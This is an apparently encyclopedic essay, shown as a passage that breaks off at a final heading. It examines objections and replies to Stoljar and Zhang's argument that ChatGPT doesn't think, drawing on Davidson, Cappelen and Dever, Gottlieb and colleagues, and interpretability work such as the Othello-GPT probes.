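# Objections to Stoljar and Zhang's argument that ChatGPT doesn't think, and the replies

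## The argument and its two premises

In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, published in the journal *Inquiry*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT does not think. Their argument from rationality has two premises. The first is that thinkers are by nature rational, a view that appears in several forms in the philosophical literature. The second is that ChatGPT, if it thinks, is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence.

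The question of whether machines can think goes back at least to Alan Turing, who asked it in 1950. Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that sceptics often cite the spectacular failures of today's systems. Stoljar and Zhang's argument doesn't depend on such failures, and would apply even to a ChatGPT that never got a fact wrong.

Daniel Stoljar is a professor of philosophy at the Australian National University. An episode of the podcast Friction, *152. Daniel Stoljar*, covers his recent book on introspection, which treats knowledge of one's own mind as a requirement of rationality. Zhihe Vincent Zhang also works on introspection. The MINT Lab, a philosophy group with an interest in AI, describes him on its page *Zhihe (Vincent) Zhang* as a doctoral candidate at the same university and an affiliate of the lab.

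The abstract of Stoljar and Zhang's article refers to "AI systems such as ChatGPT" and doesn't specify a version. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) restate the argument closely before attacking it, and they take it to cover large language models in general. ChatGPT is an application built around a language model, not the model itself. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) draws this distinction, which matters a little here because that paper calls it misleading to credit a "completely passive entity" with beliefs, referring to the bare model. The version matters less, because Stoljar and Zhang's complaint is about where the system gets its evidence, and it applies to every version that learns from text in the same way.

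### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each possible next token. Millière and Buckner write this as P(token<sub>i</sub> | token<sub>1</sub>, …, token<sub>i−1</sub>), the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", for instance, "be" might have the highest probability.

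The model acquires these probabilities in pretraining, when developers train it on a body of text that often contains trillions of words. At each point the model predicts the next token, a loss function measures how far the prediction was from the token that came next, and an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical weights to reduce the loss. Gottlieb and colleagues give a simple example. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously". If it is then trained on the whole of Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", the weights shift until it produces "peacefully" instead. This procedure compares tokens with other tokens and never compares a sentence with the state of affairs it describes.

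Pretraining produces what Millière and Buckner call a "highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". To turn it into a chatbot, developers train it further on sample prompts with suitable responses, and then on human judgements of its answers. This last step is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People score the model's outputs, developers often train a second model to predict these scores, and they adjust the first model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. When a user asks the chatbot something, it picks a next token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats.

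### The form of the argument

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational. (The rationality premise.)
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational. (The evidence premise.)
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

If T stands for "ChatGPT thinks" and R for "ChatGPT is rational", the argument has the form T → R; T → ¬R; therefore ¬T. This is valid, meaning that the conclusion has to be true if the premises are. If T is true, the rationality premise gives R and the evidence premise gives ¬R. Both cannot hold, so T is false. The premises don't contradict each other, because both are true if ChatGPT doesn't think.

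The argument's validity is not enough to persuade an undecided reader. In elementary logic, a conditional with a false first half counts as true, so anyone who already denies that ChatGPT thinks can accept both premises without further support. To persuade anyone undecided, each premise needs support that does not start from that denial. The support for the rationality premise is the general claim about thinkers, which is itself contested. The support for the evidence premise comes from supposing that ChatGPT thinks, then asking what it would believe and what those beliefs would be based on.

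"Rational" has a narrow meaning in all this. As Gottlieb and colleagues report the definitions, they run as follows.

- A *premise belief* (p-belief) is a belief from which a thinker draws a conclusion.
- A *conclusion belief* (c-belief) is the belief that the thinker arrives at.
- An inference is *correct* if and only if the premise beliefs entail or confirm the conclusion belief.
- A thinker is *rational* if and only if it makes correct inferences in most cases.

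Entailing a conclusion means guaranteeing its truth, while confirming it means giving it some support short of a guarantee. A person who believes that it rained last night and concludes that the ground is wet has made a correct inference by confirmation, since rain usually wets the ground, though a tarpaulin can keep it dry. The definitions don't require wisdom, good aims or conscious reflection. The words "in most cases" also allow for the systematic errors in human judgement that psychologists have documented since the 1970s.

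Something can fall short of this standard by being *irrational* or *arational*. An irrational thinker reasons badly, while something arational, such as a rock, does nothing that counts as good or bad reasoning. The phrase "not rational" in the evidence premise could mean either, and Gottlieb and colleagues emphasize this ambiguity. Stoljar and Zhang's own case for the premise concerns irrationality, since they argue that if ChatGPT made inferences, they would be incorrect.

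### From the word "Paris" to the city

Suppose, then, that ChatGPT thinks, and that a user has asked it for the capital of France. A simple version of its reasoning would be this:

- Premise belief: the word "Paris" usually follows the words "the capital of France is".
- Conclusion belief: Paris is the capital of France.

The premise belief is about a word and the words that tend to appear near it in English text, while the conclusion belief is about a city. Philosophers call this the difference between *mentioning* a word and *using* it. We mention the word when we say that "Paris" has five letters, and we use it when we say that Paris has bridges. Arguing that Paris must have five letters because "Paris" does would be a use-mention mistake, since it treats a fact about the name as a fact about the city. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, Stoljar and Zhang hold that a thinking ChatGPT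 would make this mistake all the time, because its premise beliefs would always be about statistical patterns among tokens and never about the world.

The Paris inference is a bad one even though its conclusion is true. It has the same form as inferring that the moon is made of cheese because the word "cheese" often follows "the moon is made of", which is plainly a bad inference. The two differ only in whether the conclusion is true, and that doesn't affect correctness, which on the definition above is a relation between the premise beliefs and the conclusion belief.

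A person who looks up the capital of France in an atlas also begins with printed words. She combines them with her beliefs that "Paris" names a certain city, that publishers check their atlases, and that people seldom write down the wrong capital. Those beliefs make it reasonable for her to draw a conclusion about the city from the words on the page. The evidence premise is, in effect, that ChatGPT has nothing comparable to add. Stoljar and Zhang and critics of that premise disagree mainly about whether its training could supply it.

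The argument gives ChatGPT such thin premise beliefs because of how it learns. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes a closely parallel argument: language models train to predict tokens "from start to finish", so any implicit beliefs they have are about statistical correlations between tokens. It contrasts them with a human speaker, Sita, who answers a question based on her beliefs about its subject and her wish to answer sincerely. Inferring the content of a model's beliefs from its training task requires care. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, which is inferring from a model's pretraining on next-token prediction that predicting tokens is all it does. The evidence premise does not quite make that claim, since it concerns the system's evidence rather than its abilities, but it does depend on training having fixed what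 that evidence is about.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same French example to make a different point. It describes *disquotation*, which is moving from mentioning a sentence to using it to make a claim about reality. People do this regularly and can check the claim against the world. On the paper's account, a language model never does this. It handles strings such as "Paris", "is", "the" and "capital", and the human reader supplies the link to France. Stoljar and Zhang, by contrast, suppose for the sake of argument that ChatGPT arrives at a belief about Paris, and then object to how it got there.

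A defender of ChatGPT could reply that its conclusion beliefs are about words too. If "Paris" usually follows "the capital of France is", it is reasonable to conclude that "Paris" will probably come next this time. Gottlieb and colleagues report that Stoljar and Zhang concede this possibility but think it helps the defender little, because the correct inferences would then concern only tokens. The concession may weaken their argument more than that suggests. By the definition above, a system that makes mostly correct inferences is rational, whatever the inferences are about. If ChatGPT's conclusions were all about tokens, the evidence premise would be false, and Stoljar and Zhang could conclude only that ChatGPT does not think about the world. That may be what matters to most people who wonder whether ChatGPT thinks, but it is a weaker claim than the one in the title of their article.

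### False, contradictory and unsupported answers

People who call ChatGPT irrational often mean something other than the evidence premise, so readers can easily mistake the premise for a version of a more familiar complaint.

The most familiar reason given for the evidence premise is that ChatGPT says false things. This does not establish the premise, because an error need not come from a bad inference. A schoolchild whose only textbook misprinted the capital of France as Lyon would have good grounds for believing it. A true belief can also rest on nothing that supports it, as the Paris case shows, so a model that stopped giving wrong answers would not refute the premise.

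Millière and Buckner discuss a more closely related worry, that language models can be "right for the wrong reasons". A model may pass a test because its training data contained similar questions, or because some superficial pattern happens to go with the correct answer. Researchers can check for this by changing a trivial detail and seeing whether the model fails, and a better model may fail less often. The evidence premise would survive even if they found no such failures, because on Stoljar and Zhang's view a model that performed flawlessly would still grasp only word patterns.

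Another complaint is that ChatGPT contradicts itself, answering "Paris" in one conversation and "Lyon" to the same question in the next. This is a failure of *coherence*, which is agreement among a system's own beliefs, answers and choices. Coherence is part of rationality in the ordinary sense, but Stoljar and Zhang's definition does not mention it. A conspiracy theorist can hold a consistent set of beliefs with no evidence for any of them. But the same evidence cannot support both a claim and its denial, so if ChatGPT inferred both from the same premises, at least one of the inferences was incorrect. If the two conversations gave it different premises, each answer might have been a correct inference. Measurements of incoherence therefore bear on the evidence premise only indirectly, and only given some view about which beliefs each answer was based on.

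According to the evidence premise, ChatGPT's evidence would not support its conclusions. To answer this, a critic has to show that the evidence is richer than Stoljar and Zhang allow, or that evidence about words can support conclusions about the world. Better test scores are relevant only if they help to show either point.

### How the argument differs from Bender and Koller's

Stoljar and Zhang end their article by contrasting their argument with a better-known one that people often take to show the same thing. In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system cannot learn meaning from linguistic form alone, that is, from the marks or sounds of a language without what they stand for. In their octopus test, two people on separate islands talk through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the signals, but it has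 never had access to the things the islanders talk about. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus does not learn what the signals mean, however well it predicts them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) places the test in the tradition of John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese manipulates Chinese symbols by following a rule book.

Both arguments start from the fact that the system learns from text, but their objections differ. Bender and Koller's octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, so the question of whether it has good grounds for a belief about coconuts doesn't arise. Stoljar and Zhang can grant that ChatGPT believes that Paris is the capital of France, and understands what that means, and still hold that it believes this on the wrong grounds. Proof that the word "Paris" in ChatGPT's output refers to Paris would seriously weaken Bender and Koller's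 argument. The evidence premise might be unaffected, since it is possible to understand a sentence completely and have no good reason to believe it.

Bender and Koller's thesis is about meaning in language, so it supports the conclusion that ChatGPT does not think only if we add that a system which does not understand its words has no thoughts of any other kind. This is not obvious, since infants and many animals seem to think without having any words. Stoljar and Zhang argue directly that ChatGPT does not think, but their argument needs the rationality premise, which Bender and Koller's does not. A critic could accept everything above about words and cities but reject this premise, replying that ChatGPT is simply a very bad thinker.

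## Must a thinker be mostly rational?

The idea that thinkers have to be mostly rational is much older than language models. In *Problems of Rationality*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson (2004) defends a version of it that grew out of a question about how to interpret an unknown language. Suppose a linguist meets people whose language nobody has ever translated. As *Donald Davidson* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she can't tell what their sentences mean without knowing what they believe, or what they believe without knowing what their sentences mean. Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*, the assumption that their beliefs are mostly true and mostly fit together. If they make the same sounds whenever a rabbit runs past, she takes the sounds to be about rabbits, and revises that guess if it stops what they say later from making sense.

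Davidson thinks the linguist must keep applying charity even after she knows the language. In his example, we can't sensibly attribute the thought that a piece of ice is melting to someone who has few true beliefs about ice, such as that it is cold, solid and related to water. Without those beliefs, nothing makes the thought a thought about ice. People can still be wrong or inconsistent, but only against a background that makes sense. *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, an essay in the same collection, describes irrationality as "a failure within the house of reason".

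This differs from the rationality premise, which concerns correct inference. Davidson partly connects the two when he says that most of our beliefs, hopes and fears depend on simple inferences that we usually don't notice. For example, we hope for rain because we believe it helps the crops and we want the crops to grow. A creature that made no such inferences would have few attitudes that we could recognise.

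But appealing to charity creates a problem for Stoljar and Zhang. A charitable interpreter who got mostly sensible answers about France from ChatGPT would credit it with beliefs about France, which support those answers, rather than beliefs about word frequencies, which don't. So anyone who accepts the rationality premise on grounds of charity has some reason to doubt the evidence premise. Davidson himself would probably not have credited ChatGPT with beliefs. In an essay on Turing's test, he argues that a typed conversation can't show that a computer means anything by its words, because meaning requires a history of dealings with other people and with objects. His argument is closer to Bender and Koller's complaint than to the argument from rationality.

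Stoljar and Zhang also cite Elisabeth Camp's 2009 paper on what it takes to have concepts. Camp argues that a conceptual thinker can recombine her ideas into new thoughts, and can entertain those thoughts when the things they are about are not present. This lets a creature use thought for purposes such as planning. But Camp's conditions mainly require flexibility, and a flexible thinker might still reason badly.

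Stoljar and Zhang themselves support the premise with a thought experiment, which Gottlieb and colleagues quote. In it, an individual never responds correctly to its evidence, so none of its premise beliefs ever entails or confirms any of its conclusion beliefs. It sees flames and concludes that the room is cold, then feels cold and concludes that today is Thursday. Stoljar and Zhang think it would be better to assume that this individual isn't a thinker at all than that it is an extremely irrational thinker. The example is persuasive, largely for the same reason as the ice example. If nothing the individual does next fits the belief that there are flames, it is hard to say why we should attribute that belief to it.

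### Humans make gross errors too

Many people's first reaction to the premise is that human beings reason terribly, yet nobody doubts that they think. Cappelen and Dever (2025) develop this reaction in *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the view that language models have minds. They call the mistake of treating poor performance as evidence that a mind is missing the *performance-existence fallacy*. Children give irrelevant answers, make things up and burst into tears because an imaginary friend told them to, but we don't conclude that they have no thoughts. Aliens with perfect recall would make the same mistake if they denied that we have minds because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago.

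The book considers three kinds of failure, all in older models from the GPT-3 to GPT-4 period. The first is hallucination. When asked for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot, ChatGPT 3.5 named a man who had supposedly done it in 1975 in about five hours, but when asked immediately afterwards whether anyone could walk across the Channel, it said no. The second is poor planning. Researchers gave models hundreds of puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks, and GPT-3 produced a workable plan about 1% of the time, compared with 78% for people. The third is fragile reasoning. ChatGPT could solve the puzzle of the farmer who has to ferry a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river in a small boat, but when told the boat was big enough for everything, it still took them across one at a time.

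Cappelen and Dever reply that all of this is true of humans as well. They then consider whether the sceptic could argue instead that models fail more often than people, more catastrophically, or at strangely easy tasks. On frequency, they point out that a success rate depends on which tasks are chosen. An eight-year-old is an excellent planner if the only task is to eat a candy bar. On catastrophic failures, they say that a bizarre answer is no longer evidence of mindlessness once we can explain it. When they told ChatGPT to read the farmer puzzle carefully and not assume that it was the familiar one, it put everything in the boat. They therefore compare its original mistake to that of a student who answers the question he expected. On easy tasks, they say that what is easy for us may be abnormal for a model. Human vision reliably mistakes the hollow back of a mask for a face that bulges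 outwards, and we attribute this to unusual conditions, not to blindness.

*Critique of some recent philosophy of LLMs minds*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls counting a model's mistakes a methodological dead end. It argues that drunk and sleepy people make mistakes in everything they do without losing the underlying abilities.

These are good replies to someone who argues from blunders, but Stoljar and Zhang don't. The human-error objection can still threaten their rationality premise by showing that poor reasoners think. However, Cappelen and Dever concede that someone who never runs a mile in under ten minutes is not an Olympic-calibre runner, and that there is plausibly some level of performance below which we can't take claims to a mental ability seriously. They only insist that humans must be above it. They also list answers to "What is the capital of Missouri?" that run from "St.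 Louis" through "Moscow" and "Grilled cheese sandwiches" to gibberish, and agree that at some point we would stop thinking the speaker had understood the question. A defender of the rationality premise could agree with nearly all of this. The dispute would then be about whether ChatGPT falls below the threshold, which is a question about the evidence premise.

### What "by and large" costs

Stoljar and Zhang have an answer to the objection about humans. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, they claim that the rationality premise holds only by and large, not that it is true by definition or necessarily true. The premise is therefore compatible with the biases that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented, such as ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is.

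How much this weakens the argument depends on what "by and large" means. If it means that every thinker makes correct inferences most of the time, human biases are no problem, since a person who misjudges probabilities still makes countless good inferences about doors, meals and bus timetables. The premise has no exceptions on this reading, and the argument remains valid.

"Thinkers are by nature rational" could also mean that thinkers are usually rational, with some exceptions. It would then resemble "dogs by nature have four legs", which is true even though some dogs have three. We can't infer from this that an animal with three legs is not a dog. On this reading, the argument shows at best that ChatGPT probably doesn't think, and how probable that is depends on how likely the reader considered it beforehand.

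If a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that ChatGPT thinks, and a 95% chance that it is rational if it does, she gives a 47.5% chance that it is a rational thinker, 2.5% that it is an irrational one, and 50% that it doesn't think. If she then accepts the evidence premise, she has to rule out that it is a rational thinker, and the chance that it thinks falls to 2.5 / 52.5, or about 5%. A reader who began at 90% ends at 4.5 / 14.5, or about 31%, which is well short of proof that ChatGPT doesn't think. The 95% figure is also generous to the argument, because our experience of thinkers comes from humans and other animals, and a language model is the sort of case in which we might expect an exception.

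A more serious difficulty is that the thought experiment doesn't match the definition of rationality. The imagined individual, who sees flames and concludes that the room is cold, makes no correct inferences, while the definition requires correct inferences in *most* cases. A system that gets 400 of 1,000 inferences right isn't rational by this definition, but the reasons for refusing to call the imagined individual a thinker don't apply to it. We could often work out what the system believed and predict what it would conclude next, and most people would call it a thinker, though a poor one.

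So the thought experiment supports only the weaker premise that if ChatGPT thinks, it makes at least some correct inferences. Combined with the original evidence premise, this doesn't show that ChatGPT doesn't think, because the 400-out-of-1,000 system satisfies both. Stoljar and Zhang could repair the argument by strengthening the evidence premise to say that ChatGPT, if it thinks, makes *no* correct inferences. Their case about words and cities arguably supports this, since it is meant to apply to every belief ChatGPT forms about the world. The repaired argument is valid and has a better first premise, but it is much easier to attack. A critic would only have to show that ChatGPT makes a modest number of correct inferences, rather than that it reasons well most of the time, and Stoljar and Zhang already allow that it might make some about tokens.

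### The argument from irrationality

Gottlieb and colleagues think that the rationality premise is simply false. They ask why it would be better to deny that the imagined individual thinks than to call it a very irrational thinker, and they offer an argument for the second description:

1. If someone is being irrational during some period, they are making incorrect inferences during it.
2. If they are making incorrect inferences, they are making inferences.
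3. If they are making inferences, they are thinking.
4. So if someone is being irrational during some period, they are thinking during it.

Stoljar and Zhang accept that irrationality consists in incorrect inference and that inferring is a form of thinking. The remaining premise is that incorrect inferences are inferences. This needs defending because some adjectives exclude the noun they modify, as a fake diamond isn't a diamond. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that "incorrect" doesn't work this way, since a maths teacher who finds a bad inference in a student's homework doesn't conclude that the student made no inference. They add that incorrect inferences also count as inferences on three very different theories of inference.

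Paul Boghossian holds that to infer is to *take* one's premises to support one's conclusion. Someone can do this when the premises don't support the conclusion and still be inferring, just as someone who sees a straight stick as bent still sees the stick.

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum require less of the thinker. On their account, an inference is a transition between sentence-like mental representations that follows a rule built into the mind. The rule depends on the form of the representations, not on what they are about, and it doesn't have to be a good rule. Gottlieb and colleagues give the example of a mind that *affirms the consequent*, which means reasoning from "if F, then G" and "G" to "F". The example is weaker than it looks, because Stoljar and Zhang count an inference as correct if the premises merely confirm the conclusion. If rain always wets the ground, wet ground is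 some evidence of rain. A better example would be a mind that went from "if F, then G" and "F" to "not G", which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account also seems to allow.

On Cameron Buckner's theory, an inference is a judgement that the present situation resembles earlier ones. He describes lions in a game reserve that have learned to attack giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed, where the giraffes can't kick. Gottlieb and colleagues imagine that a storm has left the sand slightly too shallow to stop a giraffe from kicking. A lioness judges that the scene is like the earlier ones, attacks, and gets kicked in the head. Her judgement is still an inference, though a bad one.

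All this makes it very plausible that bad inferences are inferences, but it doesn't follow that the rationality premise is false. If every thinker is rational, and everyone who is irrational thinks, then nobody is irrational overall. Stoljar and Zhang can accept that result and say that people are irrational for an afternoon, or about their investments, while remaining rational on the whole. They deny that a *wholly* irrational thinker could exist, or at least that we should ever believe we had met one. Similarly, a chess player who makes one illegal move is still playing chess, but someone who makes only illegal moves isn't. The maths student and the lioness are like the first player, since both usually get things right.

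The argument from irrationality also can't show that ChatGPT thinks. It would show that only if ChatGPT actually made bad inferences, and Stoljar and Zhang say only that its inferences would be bad if it made any.

Stoljar and Zhang would find it harder to dismiss the mind with the perverse built-in rule. If Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right, it would infer constantly and never correctly, so it would be the kind of thinker that the thought experiment is meant to rule out. Stoljar and Zhang could reject that theory of inference, or repeat that their premise isn't a necessary truth, so a merely possible counterexample doesn't refute it. Either way, they would need an argument that the thought experiment doesn't provide. Gottlieb and colleagues have shown that the premise needs more support than it has received, but not that it is false.

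### Thinking by association

In the same paper, Gottlieb and colleagues also challenge the premise in a different way. They suggest that language models, if they think at all, probably think only by association. In associative thinking, one thought leads to another because the two are linked, not because one supports the other, as when the thought of Paris brings up the thought of France. Such a step is arational, so we can't fault it as reasoning. Davidson makes a similar point about someone who remembers a name by humming a tune. The humming causes the memory without being a reason for it, and nothing irrational has happened. But Davidson has in mind people who also reason, whereas Gottlieb and colleagues propose a mind that only associates. If such a mind is possible and counts as thinking, then something can think without being rational, and the premise fails whether or not a wholly irrational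 thinker could exist.

Stoljar and Zhang could refuse to call this thinking. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that we do call it thinking in humans, as when someone hears the word "unscrupulous" and says it made them think of lawyers. But thinking *of* lawyers differs from thinking *that* lawyers are unscrupulous, and people who ask whether ChatGPT thinks usually mean the second kind of thought.

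The paper proposes to distinguish association from inference by what can change a mental transition. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may feel sick at the smell of it for years, even after learning that poison was to blame. Arguments don't break the link, but *extinction* does. This means meeting one thing repeatedly without the other, as when a dog stops salivating at a bell after hearing it many times without getting food. *Counterconditioning* also works, by attaching a new positive or negative value to the response, as a shock collar does for a dog that keeps leaving the yard. If these methods can directly change a transition and rational persuasion can't, the transition is probably associative.

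Gottlieb and colleagues then apply the test to four ways of changing a language model's behaviour.

- **Further pretraining** is extinction, since the model that gave up "sleep furiously" did so after meeting one word repeatedly without the other.
- **Fine-tuning on human feedback** is counterconditioning. A model may have picked up "that's a stupid question" from internet forums. People give the reply low scores, and the model stops producing it.
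- **Changing settings** such as temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, doesn't count, because it doesn't target any particular transition. The authors compare it to putting electrodes in someone's brain.
- **Chatting** looks like rational persuasion, but they argue that it isn't.

The way training is classified can be questioned. Teachers drill children in long division with praise and correction, and the children end up able to reason with numbers. A habit that rewards produce or remove may therefore still be a habit of inference. The test also requires that persuasion fail, so its result depends mostly on what happens when people chat with ChatGPT.

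If a user shows a model that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and then asks about 4, the model answers 9, as if it had inferred the rule y = 2x + 1. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this doesn't look much like associative learning, but they reply that the model's weights stay frozen during a conversation. Suppose a model believes that Baltimore is the capital of Texas, and a user tells it that Baltimore isn't in Texas. That is a good reason for the model to change its mind, but it can do so *for that reason* only if it believes what the user said. Since beliefs are plausibly stored in the weights, the model can't acquire that belief.

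They also consider a less demanding idea, that the user's message persuades the model by redirecting its attention. Following the philosopher Susanna Siegel, they hold that attention is open to rational criticism only when an inference controls it, as when a recruiter's prejudice leads her to notice only certain parts of a CV. So we would have to know that the model makes inferences before its attention could count as evidence that it does.

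The argument from frozen weights is the weakest part of the proposal. At the start of their paper, Gottlieb and colleagues say that thoughts include passing judgements as well as standing beliefs. Only standing beliefs are plausibly stored in the weights. As a model processes a conversation, it also computes temporary internal states that depend on what the user has written. If a model can have judgements at all, these states are an obvious place to look for them, and a user's message can change the states without changing the weights. Some people with severe amnesia can't form lasting memories, yet they can follow an argument and change their answer before they forget it, and we would call that reasoning.

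## Is ChatGPT's evidence only about words?

The evidence premise depends on the claim that if ChatGPT thought, all its premise beliefs would be about patterns of tokens. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, Stoljar and Zhang concede that such beliefs could support correct conclusions about tokens, but people who ask ChatGPT about France don't want to know about tokens.

On this argument, either ChatGPT's conclusions concern the world, in which case its evidence doesn't support them, or they concern words, in which case it isn't thinking about the world. To avoid this dilemma, ChatGPT's defenders need to show that its premises concern the world too. That possibility is hard to rule out, because the training that supposedly limits ChatGPT's premises to words also produced its conclusions. If a system trained only on text can have a belief about Paris, it can presumably also have beliefs about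 the Seine and the French government, and use them as premises.

Stoljar and Zhang could answer that ChatGPT's earliest beliefs about the world must have come from tokens, and that the step from tokens to those beliefs would contain the mistake, however many beliefs ChatGPT later combines.

### Learning from what people write

People take the same step whenever they learn something by reading. What writers write can confirm a fact about the world, provided that they are more likely to write it if it is true. Let H be the hypothesis that Paris is the capital of France, and E the evidence that most texts that name the capital name Paris. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of H once a reader has learned E:

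P(H | E) = P(E | H)P(H) / [P(E | H)P(H) + P(E | ¬H)P(¬H)]

Suppose the reader starts with a 10% chance that H is true, and thinks E has a 95% chance of occurring if H is true and a 5% chance if H is false. After learning E, she should raise her probability for H to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or about 68%. In the cheese example, the two probabilities are about equal, because people write that the moon is made of cheese as a joke and would do so whatever it was made of. The reader therefore learns nothing about what the moon is made of.

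Word patterns can therefore support conclusions about the world if the reader also believes that texts on the subject are mostly accurate. Stoljar and Zhang could reply that this belief is itself about the world, and that ChatGPT would have to get it from tokens, which would require already having the belief.

But children face a similar circularity. A four-year-old who learns from her father that whales are mammals hasn't checked how reliable he is, and most of what she could check him against came from other people. Philosophers disagree about whether she needs a belief in his reliability or may simply trust him until something goes wrong. If trust is enough for her, Stoljar and Zhang have to explain why it isn't enough for ChatGPT. If it isn't enough, much human belief rests on incorrect inferences, and the rationality premise is hard to defend.

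Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, suggest that a capable enough system could also start by forming hypotheses about what kind of world would produce the text it receives, as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see. They admit that there is little direct evidence that language models do this explicitly, but they cite an experiment by Shai and colleagues on transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. The researchers trained transformers on sequences generated by a process with hidden states, and the networks came to represent how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. The process was artificial and far simpler than the world, but the networks had learned about something that never appeared in their data.

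Cappelen and Dever also think that language models have evidence, but they only partly accept the comparison with testimony. If you tell ChatGPT the colour of your car and then ask what colour it is, its evidence is plainly what you told it. But ChatGPT can also say that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia when you haven't told it that. In their view, it is too simplistic to say that the training data told it, because a model that doesn't yet understand English can't be told anything in English. They add that models know things that weren't in the data and reject things that were.

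Neither reason is decisive. Pretraining is gradual, so a model is trained on much of its text after it has become good at English, and children also learn facts while still learning to speak. Rejecting some of the data is also what we would expect of someone who weighs testimony. A better reason for doubt is that training adjusts a model's weights directly, and nothing in the procedure requires the model to first believe that a text says something and then conclude that it is true.

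Cappelen and Dever suggest that ChatGPT believes something because it is disposed to say it, and that this disposition is also its evidence. They compare this to our sense of grammar. English speakers can tell that an absurd sentence is grammatical without being able to state the rule, and we treat that feeling as evidence because long exposure to the language shaped it. ChatGPT's inclination to say "Ulaanbaatar" might similarly be a way of "seeing" what the capital of Mongolia is, though Cappelen and Dever allow that this may be evidence only in an extended sense.

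The comparison is imperfect because our sense of grammar is evidence about language, and the capital of Mongolia is not a fact about language. ChatGPT's inclination to name Ulaanbaatar is a good guide to Mongolia only if the texts it was trained on were. But if the inclination works like perception, ChatGPT doesn't infer the resulting belief from premises about tokens, just as we don't infer that there is a chair in front of us from premises about light. Stoljar and Zhang define rationality only in terms of inferences, so the belief about Ulaanbaatar would not count against ChatGPT. Its rationality would depend on what it inferred from that belief, for example that the Mongolian parliament probably meets there.

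A sceptic might object that ChatGPT can't check any of this by looking. Cappelen and Dever reply that more testimony can settle doubts about testimony, and that people can't step outside all their evidence either. This reply is fair but limited, because someone who can visit a city can discover errors that every book repeats.

### What a model trained on text can represent

Many writers think that a system trained to predict words can only deal with words. According to *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), we are really asking a model which words are likely to come next, even after fine-tuning. In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, Titus (2024) says that such systems exploit statistics about which words occur together.

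Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a good way to predict words. A model predicting the next word of a physics textbook would do better if it had some grasp of physics. Researchers can examine a model's internal states to check whether it has developed such representations.

Millière and Buckner describe two conditions that such a state should meet. It must carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information. Researchers test the first condition with a *probe*, a small separate program trained to read a feature off the network's internal activity. They test the second by altering that activity and checking whether the output changes as it should.

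The best-known example concerns Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a description of the board. The resulting model, Othello-GPT, mostly produced legal moves. The researchers then trained probes to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

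As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, this alone doesn't show that the model represents the board. The activity might only record the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the position from those moves. So the researchers altered the activity to change the colour of a square, and the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. This worked even for positions that no legal game could reach. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves, and a model trained only on games that began with three of them did just as well on games that began with the fourth.

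Othello-GPT's predictions therefore depend on internal states that track the board, which is not a pattern of tokens. If those states were beliefs, the model would be correctly inferring the position of the discs from the list of moves, since the moves and the rules together determine it. It would also be correctly inferring which moves are legal next, since the position determines that. Ordinary text is less reliable evidence, because an encyclopedia can be wrong about France in a way that a list of legal moves can't be wrong about the board. The experiment shows that a model trained on tokens can represent something other than tokens, but it doesn't show that a model can tell reliable text from unreliable text.

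Othello is also a small, closed world, and Goldstein and Levinstein note that its rules resemble a grammar. Later research suggests that Othello-GPT relies partly on thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles.

Some of the evidence from larger models is closer to the Paris case. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Gurnee and Tegmark could recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the internal activity of Meta's Llama-2 language models. Such a probe can't by itself show that a model uses the information. Other researchers traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku turns a prompt into an answer. They found that it combines separately stored facts, and that the same core features become active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, with separate machinery producing the words at the end.

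The finding about languages is a problem for the claim about tokens. If a state is active whichever language the text is in, it isn't a belief about how often one English word follows another. Stoljar and Zhang could reply that the state is about a pattern found in all three languages. But the less the pattern depends on particular words, the harder it is to distinguish a belief about the pattern from a belief about what the words refer to.

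ChatGPT was also fine-tuned on human preferences after pretraining. Millière and Buckner discuss a proposal by Mollo and Millière that such fine-tuning can give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world. People who score answers often reward factual accuracy, so training favours states that help produce accurate answers. This depends on how well the scorers can recognise accuracy, but it means that facts about the world, and not only the next token, have influenced ChatGPT's weights.

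None of this establishes that the representations are beliefs, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave that question open. Millière and Buckner cite tests of probes that researchers had trained to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements, so they were probably detecting something that merely correlates with truth. But this uncertainty doesn't help Stoljar and Zhang much. Their premise begins with the supposition that ChatGPT has beliefs, and the evidence suggests that if it does, some of them are about more than words.

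### Words with a history

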